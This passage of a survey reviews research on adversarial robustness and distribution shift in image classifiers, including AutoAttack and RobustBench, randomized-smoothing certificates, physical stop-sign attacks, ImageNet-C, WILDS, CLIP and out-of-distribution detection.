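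By July 2018, three papers had overturned 18 published defences, according to Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed to target a particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 more defences from leading conferences, even though each had come with an attempted adaptive evaluation. No single attack would have worked on all 13, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that testers cannot automate the work and have to design an attack by hand for each defence.

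Developers are poorly placed to test their own defences. They have to rule out every method of attack, although an attacker needs only one that works, and a developer who has spent a year on a defence has little reason to keep looking for the attack that breaks it. The same problem recurred with defences for language models.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A standard automatic test can catch obvious failures, even if the best tests are made by hand. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes and use different loss functions. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between two classes. The fourth, Square Attack, changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help. It doesn't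 use gradients, so it can work even when a defense hides them.

An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Combining attacks matters even when they are about equally strong. If two attacks each fool a model on 40 of 100 images, and 10 of the second attack's 40 are images on which the first failed, together they succeed on 50. The settings are the same for every model, so developers cannot make a defence look better by choosing a weak step size or stopping the attack early.

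RobustBench is a public leaderboard that runs AutoAttack on submitted models under fixed threat models and offers many of the models for download. Its founding paper, *RobustBench*, notes that AutoAttack measured lower robust accuracy than the original publications had reported in almost every case. The benchmark restricts which kinds of models may enter, and accepts results from outsiders' adaptive attacks when these lower a model's score.

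Some entries show how badly the earlier tests had failed. An ordinary network on the CIFAR-10 list has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. Four published defences are almost no better, with robust accuracies between 0% and 1.35%. The network of Mądry and colleagues has 44.04%, close to the 45.8% they measured in 2017.

The table below gives the most robust CIFAR-10 model from each year in the RobustBench list, where attacks can change each pixel value by at most 8/255. Robust accuracy here is the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced.

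| Year of publication | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2022 | 91.58% | 65.79% |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, published in June 2026, still ranks the 2024 model first. Robust accuracy rose by about 22 points from 2018 to 2020 and by about 8 points in the next four years, and the later gains required a lot of extra data. The leading model was trained on 300 million additional synthetic images, while CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images. It still misclassifies about a quarter of the test images when an attacker can change them by up to 8/255. On CIFAR-100, a similar task with a hundred classes, the best entry on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 42.66%.

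Such differences in data make it hard to tell which method is better. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) notes that entries also differ in network size and training compute, so a higher rank may have little to do with the training algorithm. The ranking is still useful to someone who wants the most robust model available and does not care how the developer achieved it.

The RobustBench table does not directly show how much accuracy on unaltered inputs models lose in exchange for robustness. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared this "clean" accuracy in RobustBench models and ordinary ones. On average, the CIFAR-10 models in the table's category were 12.0 percentage points behind the best ordinary model and 7.6 points behind ordinary models of the same or a closely related design. The ten most robust were 5.9 points behind the best ordinary model. An organisation whose inputs are rarely attacked would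 have lower accuracy across all its ordinary inputs if it used such a model.

The standard test did not remove the need for adaptive attacks. One 2024 defence, MeanSparse, modifies a trained network's internal values to weaken the effect of an attack. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have been the highest score on the list. Its score fell to 73.10% under an attack that replaced the defence's non-smooth step with a smooth approximation, the same idea that had defeated the rounding defences. Another defence fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when attackers used images made to fool the model it was based on. AutoAttack alone had overestimated robustness in both cases, as Tramèr and colleagues would have predicted.

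*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool. Other researchers have started to test the attacks themselves. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, which runs many attacks on the same models with the same computing budget and ranks them by how close each comes to the best result any of them found. This can identify a weak attack, but an input that every attack misses would not affect the ranking.

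### Certificates from random noise

Certified robustness is a proof that no change to a given input within a stated limit can alter the model's answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) showed how to get such a proof for almost any classifier, including large neural networks.

Their method makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and has the original classifier label all of them. The most common label is the answer of a new, "smoothed" classifier. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the most common label has probability at least $p$, and $p$ is above one half, then no change with an $\ell_2$ length below

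$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, it gives 2.33, so the radius is 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16.

The proof bounds how much an attacker could reduce the winning label's share of the vote by moving the image. It assumes only that the original classifier gives the winning label to at least a share $p$ of the noisy copies around the old position. In the worst case, a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's move separates the two labels, and moving the image a distance $s$ reduces the share to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-s/\sigma)$. With the same numbers, a move of 1.0 reduces it from 99% to about 63%, so the answer stays the same, and a move of 1.16 ties the vote. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be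 certified without more information about the classifier.

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so the certifier estimates it. In the paper's experiments, it used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to find a lower bound for that label's probability. The chance of a wrong certificate was at most 0.1%. Even if the network gave all 100,000 copies the same label, the lower bound would be slightly below 1, which caps the radius at about 1.9 for $\sigma=0.5$. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds.

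On ImageNet, the method correctly classified and certified 49% of photographs for changes up to a length of 0.5, 37% up to 1.0 and 12% up to 3.0. A length of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel value from black to white, or a thousand values by 8 steps each. Adding more noise allows the method to certify against larger changes but makes the images harder to recognise. The classifier with 49% certified accuracy classified 67% of unaltered photographs correctly, while the one with 12% classified 44% correctly.

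The certificate also covers only changes of limited $\ell_2$ length. If an attacker alters all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the usual per-value limit on RobustBench, the $\ell_2$ length of the change is 8/255 × √3,072 ≈ 1.74. A certificate with a radius of 1.16 does not cover this change.

Even inside the radius, the proof covers only the ideal smoothed classifier. In practice, a program estimates that classifier's answer from a limited number of copies and abstains when the vote is too close. With 100 copies, the program took 0.15 seconds per photograph and abstained on 12% of photographs. With 10,000, it abstained on 1% but needed a hundred times as much computation. An attacker can make the program abstain by altering an image so that the vote is nearly tied, which may be enough if the aim is to stop the system from working.

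A certificate shows only that nearby images get the same answer, which may be wrong. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) cites an attack on certified defences called the Shadow Attack. It makes changes that are hard to see but larger than the certified limit, so that the altered image gets a certificate for the wrong label. The certificate is still mathematically valid, but it will mislead a user who takes it as a sign that the image is genuine.

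### Proofs by abstract interpretation

Another approach analyses the network itself, without random sampling. In 2018, Timon Gehr, Petar Tsankov, Martin Vechev and colleagues, most of them at ETH Zurich, presented an analyser called AI². It used abstract interpretation, a technique that software engineers had long used to prove that a program can't reach a faulty state. The analyser takes a shape that contains all the allowed inputs and calculates a shape that contains all the possible results, rather than running the network on one input at a time.

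The simplest shape is a range for each value. Suppose $x_1$ lies between 0 and 2, $x_2$ lies between 1 and 3, and a layer of the network computes $2x_1-x_2$. From the ranges alone, the result could be anywhere from −3 to 3. But the two inputs may be related, and AI² could also use a shape called a zonotope, which keeps track of that. An example in *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (2026) writes them as

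$$x_1=1+0.5a+0.5b,\qquad x_2=2+0.5a+0.5c$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ each lie between −1 and 1. Both inputs contain $a$, so they partly move together. Now $2x_1-x_2=0.5a+b-0.5c$, which can only lie between −2 and 2. The analyser repeats this kind of calculation through every layer. If at the end the correct label has the highest score throughout the final shape, no allowed change can alter the answer.

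The shape, a zonotope, has to contain every possible result, but it usually contains some impossible ones too. A common operation in neural networks replaces negative numbers with zero, which bends the true set of results. A zonotope can't bend, so it has to cover extra space. If any of that extra space gives a wrong label, the analyser cannot certify the network, even if no real input would cause an error. *Optimization and Abstraction* (2019) gives a small, robust network that the analyser can verify only by splitting the shape into two zonotopes. More splitting makes the analysis more precise but slower.

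A failed proof is not evidence of a vulnerability, so a verifier can pass the unclear cases to an exact solver. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes RefineZono, which does this and gave complete answers for a 150-neuron MNIST network with perturbation limits up to 0.03, a tenth of the limit that Mądry and colleagues used. According to Cohen and colleagues, no method of this general kind had worked on a network large enough for ImageNet by 2019.

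Developers can train a network to be easy to verify, but this lowers its accuracy. RobustBench lists one such CIFAR-10 model from 2020, with 44.73% clean accuracy and 32.24% provable robust accuracy. Its accuracy under the best known attacks is 32.64%, so the proof understates its robust accuracy by at most 0.40 percentage points. The network of Mądry and colleagues has no proof but is more accurate on both clean and attacked images, and most buyers would probably prefer it. The proof also depends on the analyser's rules being correct, and *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) treats verifying those rules as a separate problem.

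### Stop signs

All these attacks alter a digital file. A physical attack has to alter an object, which a camera will see from different distances and angles and in different light. Kevin Eykholt and colleagues tested such an attack in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) by putting black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The classifier gave the wrong label the researchers had chosen in 100% of the laboratory images and 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car.

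To decide where to put stickers on a sign, the researchers first ran an attack that tends to concentrate its changes in a few places, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains. They used a second attack to choose the colours, then printed the stickers and stuck them on the sign. The stickers were easy to see, although a passer-by might have taken them for graffiti.

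It is less clear whether this attack would have worked on a car. The experiment targeted a classifier, which labels a picture of a sign, but a car also needs a detector to find the sign in a street scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), a reply that used data shared by Eykholt's group, disputed the wider conclusion. The 84.8% is also a share of video frames, and a car that combines many frames, a map and the behaviour of other traffic might still stop. The experiment showed that an attack can still work when printed and filmed by a moving camera, but not that it would cause an accident.

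### Are small changes a realistic threat?

Gilmer and colleagues raised a more basic objection to the stop sign example, that an attacker could simply knock the sign over. This requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Signs also get knocked over by accident, so a car has to cope with missing signs anyway. The researchers doubted that anyone should want a classifier that resists invisible changes if it is worse at recognising ordinary signs.

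"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (2018) reviewed more than fifty papers on defences, nearly all of which used the same rules. The attacker receives a random image from the dataset and may change it only within a small norm limit. The paper called these "abstract, toy games" and found no compelling example of a real product where an attacker would have to keep the changed input indistinguishable from the original. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers don't mind. A spammer can compose a new image from scratch, and a malware author can rewrite any code as long as the program still works.

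The norm is also a poor measure of what people notice. Hardly anyone will see that a photograph has been shifted sideways by one pixel, but the change is large in any of the usual norms. Two altered photographs at the same $\ell_2$ distance from the original can look very different, one almost untouched and the other obviously damaged. Raising the limit does not solve this, because it admits more visible changes along with the invisible ones.

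Ian Goodfellow, who had introduced the fast gradient sign method, co-wrote the paper. His 2014 paper had treated small changes to inputs as evidence that networks with high test accuracy had not learned the concepts behind the labels, an argument that did not depend on an attacker. Gilmer and colleagues accept that there can be reasons of this kind to study small changes, but they criticize papers that present such work as improving security.

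Mądry and colleagues defended the small-norm limit as a "stepping stone" towards fully resistant models. They agreed that researchers needed better measures of visual similarity. But a precise limit lets a developer aim for resistance to every attack within it, including those not yet invented. Because developers had stated the allowed change in advance, Athalye and colleagues could show that the developers' defences had failed.

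Another argument for the small-norm test is that most attackers who can make large changes to an input can also make small ones. A model that fails under a change of 8/255 will also fail against an attacker with more freedom. Passing does not show that a model can withstand larger changes, so the test is better for ruling models out than for approving them. A failure matters for security only if someone can control the input that precisely and has no easier way to get the same result.

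Gilmer and colleagues have the stronger case on security, since defenders of the small-norm limit mostly argue that it is a useful scientific problem, not that real attackers obey it. For the bank in the first section, it is unclear what a limit of 8/255 would mean for fields such as the merchant or the hour. Before the bank's testers can run PGD or ask for a certificate, they have to write down which fields a thief can change, by how much, and at what cost.

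## Benchmarks for natural shift and unfamiliar inputs, 2016 to 2022

While security researchers were breaking each other's defences, other groups measured how models fail when the data changes but nobody is attacking them. This requires labelled examples from the new distribution, so these groups spent much of their effort making or collecting them. Some researchers also tried to do without labels by flagging inputs that look unlike the training data.

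### Damaged photographs

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test set made by using a program to corrupt ImageNet's validation images. Its 15 kinds of corruption are grouped into noise, blur, weather, and digital faults such as JPEG compression. Each kind has five levels of severity. The corruptions do not depend on the model being tested, so ImageNet-C measures average performance under common faults, whereas PGD searches for the worst change to each image.

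Some corruptions are harder to cope with than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by AlexNet's. If $E_{s,c}$ is the model's error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, its corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The overall score is the mean over the 15 corruptions. ResNet-50 scored 76.7%. On uncorrupted images it made 55% as many errors as AlexNet (23.9% against 43.5%), so corruption removed much of its advantage over AlexNet.

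A second formula subtracts each model's error rate on clean images before dividing. For example, AlexNet's error rates at five increasing levels of fog might be 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%, and a newer network's might be 40%, 50%, 65%, 80% and 90%. The corruption error is 325/395, or 82%, so the newer network is better in fog. But with the clean error rates above, fog added 177.5 points to AlexNet's total and 205.5 to the newer network's, so the relative corruption error is 116%. Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no improvement on this relative measure between AlexNet and the ResNets, which means the newer networks did better on damaged images mainly because they did better on all images.

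The mean across corruptions can hide a serious weakness. SqueezeNet, a small network, was slightly more accurate than AlexNet on clean images but made 34% more errors on JPEG-compressed ones. The mean also gives every corruption equal weight, however often it occurs in practice. A company choosing a model for a security camera needs the scores for noise and fog but can probably ignore some of the others.

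The rules of ImageNet-C discourage training on the benchmark's corruptions, because earlier work had shown that a network trained on one kind of blur may still fail on another. A companion set, ImageNet-P, contains short sequences of slightly changing images and is used to measure how often a model's answer changes. An adversarial defence that attackers had already bypassed did well on ImageNet-P, so a method that fails against attackers can still help with everyday variation.

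### New photographs

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tried to recreate ImageNet's validation set without changing anything, whereas Hendrycks and Dietterich could choose exactly what changed. They repeated the original process, taking Flickr images uploaded at around the same time as the originals and paying Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to check the labels under the original instructions. They called the resulting 10,000 images ImageNetV2, and also made a new test set of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10.

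Every model's accuracy fell, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%.

Recht and colleagues considered three explanations. Chance could account for about one point either way on a test set of 10,000 images, which is far too little. Another possibility was that developers had tuned their models to the old test images over nearly a decade. In that case the latest models, with the most tuning behind them, should have lost the most. They lost slightly less, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. For ImageNet, a straight line summarised the results:

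$$\text{new accuracy}=1.11\times\text{old accuracy}-20.2\%$$

The remaining explanation was a difference between the two sets of images. When the team kept only the easiest images from its pool of candidates, the models recovered almost exactly their original accuracy. So a small difference in how people select images can lower accuracy by as much as the field had gained in about five years. The old scores still ranked models reliably, but they predicted accuracy poorly, even on images from the same website.

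Barbu and colleagues released ObjectNet the same year to try to remove the biases of internet photographs. According to *Spoken ObjectNet* (2021), they collected entirely new images and controlled the camera's viewpoint. The images show common household objects, and the licence forbids training on them. Of the 50,000 images, 18,574 show objects from the 113 categories that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) reports a drop of about 40% to 45% from ImageNet accuracy.

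The cause of the drop is less clear. ImageNet photographs often show one isolated object, while ObjectNet photographs tend to include several. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) points out that a model could lose accuracy because of this clutter rather than the unusual viewpoints. To address this, the paper tested models on only the contents of a box drawn around each object.

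### Hospitals, regions and users

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is closer to the problems companies have than photographs of chairs from odd angles are. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues worked with specialists in several fields to assemble its ten datasets, which have shifts that occur in practice. In one, a model has to find tumours in tissue slides from a hospital whose slides it never trained on. Differences in how hospitals stain their slides are probably the main source of variation. In another, a model trained on satellite images from before 2013 has to recognise land use in images from 2016 onwards, and its score is its accuracy in the region where it is least accurate.

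The table below gives results for six of the datasets. The "familiar data" column shows the score without the shift, and for comments and reviews it shows the average over everyone. The last column shows the best result from three training methods designed for shifts.

| Task and shift | Measure under shift | Familiar data | Under shift | Best special method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours, new hospital | Accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% | 68.4% |
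| Wild animals, new cameras | F1 score, averaged over species | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 |
| Land use, later years | Accuracy in worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% | 31.7% |
| Product reviews, new users | Accuracy for user at 10th percentile | 71.9% | 53.8% | 53.3% |
| Toxic comments | Accuracy for worst-served group | 92.2% | 56.0% | 70.0% |
| Code completion, new projects | Accuracy on method and class names | 75.4% | 67.9% | 65.9% |

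A lower score on new data may only mean that the new data is harder. Where they could, Koh and colleagues checked for this by adding some data from the new setting to the training set and testing on the rest. For the satellite images, this raised accuracy in the worst region from 32.3% to 48.6%, so much of the loss came from the shift.

WILDS also excluded datasets on which a real shift did not appreciably reduce performance, including street scenes from different locations and restaurant reviews by different users. It therefore shows that realistic shifts can greatly reduce performance, but a company can't use it to estimate how often they do, because it includes only datasets with large drops.

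Training data often comes from several known sources, or domains, such as hospitals, and the three special methods make use of this. CORAL penalises a network if the averages and covariances of its internal features differ between domains. IRM penalises features that would need a different final classifier in each domain. Group DRO minimises the loss on whichever domain is currently worst. The only large gain was on toxic comments, where the groups in the test also appear in training, so a method can give more weight to the neglected ones, which it cannot do for a hospital that is absent from training.

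Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, had reached a similar result earlier that year. Their testbed, DomainBed, had seven datasets, nine algorithms and three rules for choosing a model's settings. The choice of rule matters because a developer who tunes a method on its accuracy in the new domain has used labels that would not exist in practice. They argued that a method is incomplete unless its inventors also say how to choose the settings. When they implemented everything carefully, ordinary training on the pooled data did as well as the best specialised methods. Part of the progress in earlier papers had probably come from tuning the new method more carefully than its rivals.

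### Accuracy on old and new data

The straight line for ImageNetV2 turned out to be common. Taori and colleagues used such lines to separate two kinds of improvement. Let $\beta(a)$ be the accuracy on new data that the line predicts for an ordinary model with accuracy $a$ on old data. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{old}}(f)\big)$$

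A model can have positive effective robustness and still be a bad choice. The ImageNetV2 line predicts 68.6% accuracy on new data for a model with 80% accuracy on old data. Suppose a training method changes these figures to 66% on new data and 75% on old data. The line predicts 63.1% for a 75% model, so effective robustness is 2.9 points, but the model is now worse on both datasets. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on new data that the method causes, which here is −2.6 points. Few of their 204 models scored above zero on both measures, and none had a large gain on both.

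In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found strong correlations between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on shifted data. They found them on variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, on the satellite and wildlife datasets from WILDS, and on an artificial task of estimating an object's pose. The relation held across network designs, training set sizes and lengths of training. It was also much tighter than the theory of Ben-David and colleagues would suggest, since their bound only sets an upper limit on the error on shifted data.

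*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) turned the pattern into a method for estimating accuracy on new images. Where networks' accuracies on old and new images lie on a line, the rates at which pairs of networks make the same prediction lie on a similar line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a developer with several networks can estimate their accuracy without labelling the new images. Average Thresholded Confidence, another method with this aim, uses one model's confidence instead.

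Miller and colleagues found exceptions, with weaker correlations for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 and for the tumour slides. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) that noisy data together with irrelevant features can reverse the relation, so that the models that score best on old data do worst on new data. Banks often have both, since some fraud goes unreported and a transaction record has many fields. The evidence for the line also comes almost entirely from images, so a bank should check that it holds in its own data before relying on it.

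### What CLIP changed

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions from the web. It could sort images into ImageNet's categories using the category names, without training on ImageNet itself. On the shifted test sets it was far more accurate than ImageNet-trained models with similar ImageNet accuracy, a much larger gain than years of work on special training methods had achieved.

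One explanation is that the shifts were no longer new to models trained on web images. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION, a public collection of web images, and easily found pictures with the noise, blur and compression of ImageNet-C. A web-trained model's score on ImageNet-C may therefore be a poor guide to how it handles faults that were not in its training data. But exposure to more images is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) ranked a large pool of models by accuracy on shifted data, and models trained on images paired with text took 14 of the top 15 places. The best of them reached 87%, compared with 79% for the best model trained on a similarly large collection without text.

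To test the first explanation, Li, Klein and colleagues invented six distortions that are rare even on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with stickers. When sorting images into 16 broad classes, a large CLIP-based model had 99.8% accuracy on clean images, 88.2% on images with a checkerboard of light and dark squares, 45.2% on mosaics and 24.6% on images with stickers. So exposure to ordinary corruptions had not made the model robust to every distortion.

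Nineteen people also took the test in a laboratory. The best models did much better than the best person on three distortions, including stickers, and about as well on the other three. This is good evidence that modern models had become more robust in general, and had not just memorised the old corruptions.

ImageNet-C is now saturated, and scores on the other shifted test sets from the ImageNet era are also levelling off. Among nine models trained on LAION images, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 10 points on the older test sets and 27 points on LAION-C. A vendor that reports a high ImageNet-C score for a current model has shown very little about the model's robustness, unless the buyer's own images have exactly the faults that ImageNet-C tests.

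### Equal test scores, different behaviour

A line fitted to models of very different accuracy is little help in choosing between models with almost the same score, which is the choice companies usually face. D'Amour and colleagues studied this situation in a 2020 paper, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. The first section gave a small example, in which two fraud scores matched on every old transaction but differed for new phones.

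"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" (2020) describes models trained the same way except for the random seed, which affects things like the network's starting values. The models had nearly equal scores on ordinary test data but differed more on special tests, such as retinal photographs from a camera type missing from the training data. The paper includes similar examples from language processing, medical records and genomics.

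WILDS shows the same thing. When Koh and colleagues repeated the training of their comment classifier, the standard deviation was 0.1 percentage points for average accuracy and 3.6 points for accuracy on the worst-served group. A developer who picked one of these models by its average accuracy would in effect be picking its accuracy for that group at random.

More held-out data of the same kind can't solve this problem, because the models perform equally well on it. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing for the specific behaviour that an application needs. Someone therefore has to know what that behaviour is, and a model needs testing again after retraining, even if its average score is unchanged.

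### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A model that sometimes receives unfamiliar inputs would be safer if it could flag them. The simplest method uses the model's confidence. A classifier computes a score $z_k$ for each class $k$ and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula, $p_k=e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed flagging an input if the largest of these probabilities is low. The paper gave out-of-distribution detection its name, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021).

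A classifier's softmax probabilities are not reliable in themselves. One classifier for handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise. Softmax exponentiates the class scores, so a score 4.6 higher than each of the other nine is enough for 92% confidence. But correct answers on familiar images tend to have even higher confidence, so ranking inputs by confidence still helps separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

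Researchers measure the quality of the ordering with the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots true positives against false positives at every threshold. It equals the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one, so guessing gives 50%. If three familiar inputs score 0.99, 0.95 and 0.70 and two unfamiliar ones score 0.90 and 0.60, five of the six pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 83%.

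Hendrycks and Gimpel reached an AUROC of 95% when distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes. For a program that labels parts of speech in newspaper text, the AUROC was 80% for detecting tweets but only 61% for detecting blog posts, which are closer in style to newspapers.

A detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. For example, suppose a detector flags 90% of unfamiliar transactions and 5% of familiar ones, at a bank where 1 transaction in 1,000 is unfamiliar. In a million transactions it raises 900 correct alarms and 49,950 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct. AUROC doesn't reflect this because it doesn't depend on the proportion of transactions that are unfamiliar.

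Later methods changed the score:

- ODIN rescales the class scores and makes a small change to the input that widens the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), it reduced the share of unfamiliar images that passed as familiar from 34.7% to 4.3%, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar ones.
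- The Mahalanobis method measures how far an input's internal features lie from the centre of the nearest class, allowing for how much the features normally vary.
- The energy score combines all the class scores instead of using only the largest probability.
- ViM combines features and class scores.
- Outlier exposure trains the model to be uncertain about a chosen collection of unfamiliar inputs.

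No out-of-distribution detection method is best everywhere, and the original confidence score is still competitive. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that ViM did not consistently beat simpler methods. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the tests with new classes, but it reduced accuracy on shifted images of known classes, such as blurred pictures, by over 10%.

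All these methods have trouble with unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy, then gave it pictures of dogs. The Mahalanobis method detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. The network had needed only the features that separate cats from vehicles, and dogs share most of those features with cats. Confidence fails for the same reason, since it is computed from those features.

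Larger models are better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, but performance improves slowly with size. Li, Lu and colleagues estimated the best result any detector could get from a network's features by training a simple classifier on labelled examples of familiar and unfamiliar images. Even with a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, this ideal detector fell more than five points short of a perfect AUROC on a hard ImageNet test. Real detectors did worse because they have to be designed without knowing which features will distinguish the unfamiliar inputs.

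### Detecting a shift in a whole stream

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared two-sample tests, which check whether two collections of inputs come from the same distribution. Most commercial drift tests have this form. A thousand slightly unusual transactions can be strong evidence that the inputs have shifted, even though one unusual transaction is weak evidence.

For a single number such as the payment amount, a common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every possible amount $z$, it compares the share of old payments up to $z$ with the share of new payments up to $z$. The test statistic is the largest difference:

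$$Z=\sup_z\,|F_{\text{old}}(z)-F_{\text{new}}(z)|$$

With 1,000 payments in each sample, a difference of about 6.1 percentage points is significant at the usual 5% level. Testing ten independent features this way gives up to a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises the required difference to about 7.7 points, so a real change of 7 points in one feature would go unnoticed.

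An image has thousands of values, so Rabanser and colleagues first compressed each input to a few numbers. They tried standard statistical compression, random projections, neural networks and the output of the classifier already in use. They then simulated shifts in MNIST and CIFAR-10, including noise, missing classes and adversarial images, and tested each method on 10 to 10,000 new images. The best method overall ran a separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each of the classifier's output probabilities. This method is convenient for companies because they already have those outputs.

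Compression can discard what changed, so the test will miss the change if new inputs differ from old ones but produce the same distribution of outputs. Rabanser and colleagues thought this unlikely to happen by accident, and did not offer the method as a defence against attackers, who could cause it deliberately.

Large samples cause the opposite problem. With 100,000 payments in each sample and the same ten tests, a difference of 0.8 points is significant. A busy bank would get an alarm almost every day, because customers' behaviour always varies slightly. A significant result means the data has probably changed, but the bank still has to find out whether the change matters.

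### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argued in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that researchers should judge a monitor by how many wrong predictions it catches. A fraud model, for example, may handle an unfamiliar payment correctly and still miss a thief's ordinary-looking purchase. In their experiments, very good detection of unfamiliar inputs could give a false impression of safety, and the detector that was best at spotting such inputs was not always the best at catching errors.

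Two papers from 2026 show that shift detectors can miss harmful changes or flag harmless ones. *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a shift that substantially reduced the performance of models that read program code. Every detector tested on the classification tasks had an AUROC below 59% on that shift. In *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a model that predicted incomes from US census data had data on men as its reference and was tested on women. The inputs had clearly changed, but accuracy was 9.5 points higher, so an alarm would have been false for anyone concerned with errors.

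Li, Lu and colleagues make the more radical complaint that the usual detectors do not establish whether an input comes from another distribution. A confidence score measures how strongly a model favors one label over the others. A familiar kind of photograph can score low because it contains both a cat and a dog, while a striped fabric unlike anything in the training data may score high. In their view, no adjustment to the score can fix this, because training only on familiar classes does not require a model to learn what sets them apart from everything else.

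One reply is that some of the bad results came from faulty tests. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, examined a detector with an AUROC of 0.326 on office documents, much worse than guessing. The supposedly unfamiliar class was memos, which had been in the training data. Retraining without them raised the AUROC to 0.911. But this mistake does not explain much of the wider problem, since a check of 24 standard pairs of datasets raised only one alarm, for a pair that is hard for other reasons. On the corrected tests, a classifier given labelled examples of the unfamiliar inputs still separated them from familiar ones far better than any detector without such examples, as Li, Lu and colleagues would predict.

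A more practical reply is to use two scores, one for how familiar the input looks and one for how confident the model is in its answer. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, accept a prediction only if both scores are high enough. They count an accepted prediction as a failure if the input was unfamiliar or the label was wrong. Using two scores worked clearly better than using one when inputs were very unfamiliar, but only marginally better when they were close to the training data. In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel had already treated errors and unfamiliar inputs as two problems, but much of the later research studied only one of them.

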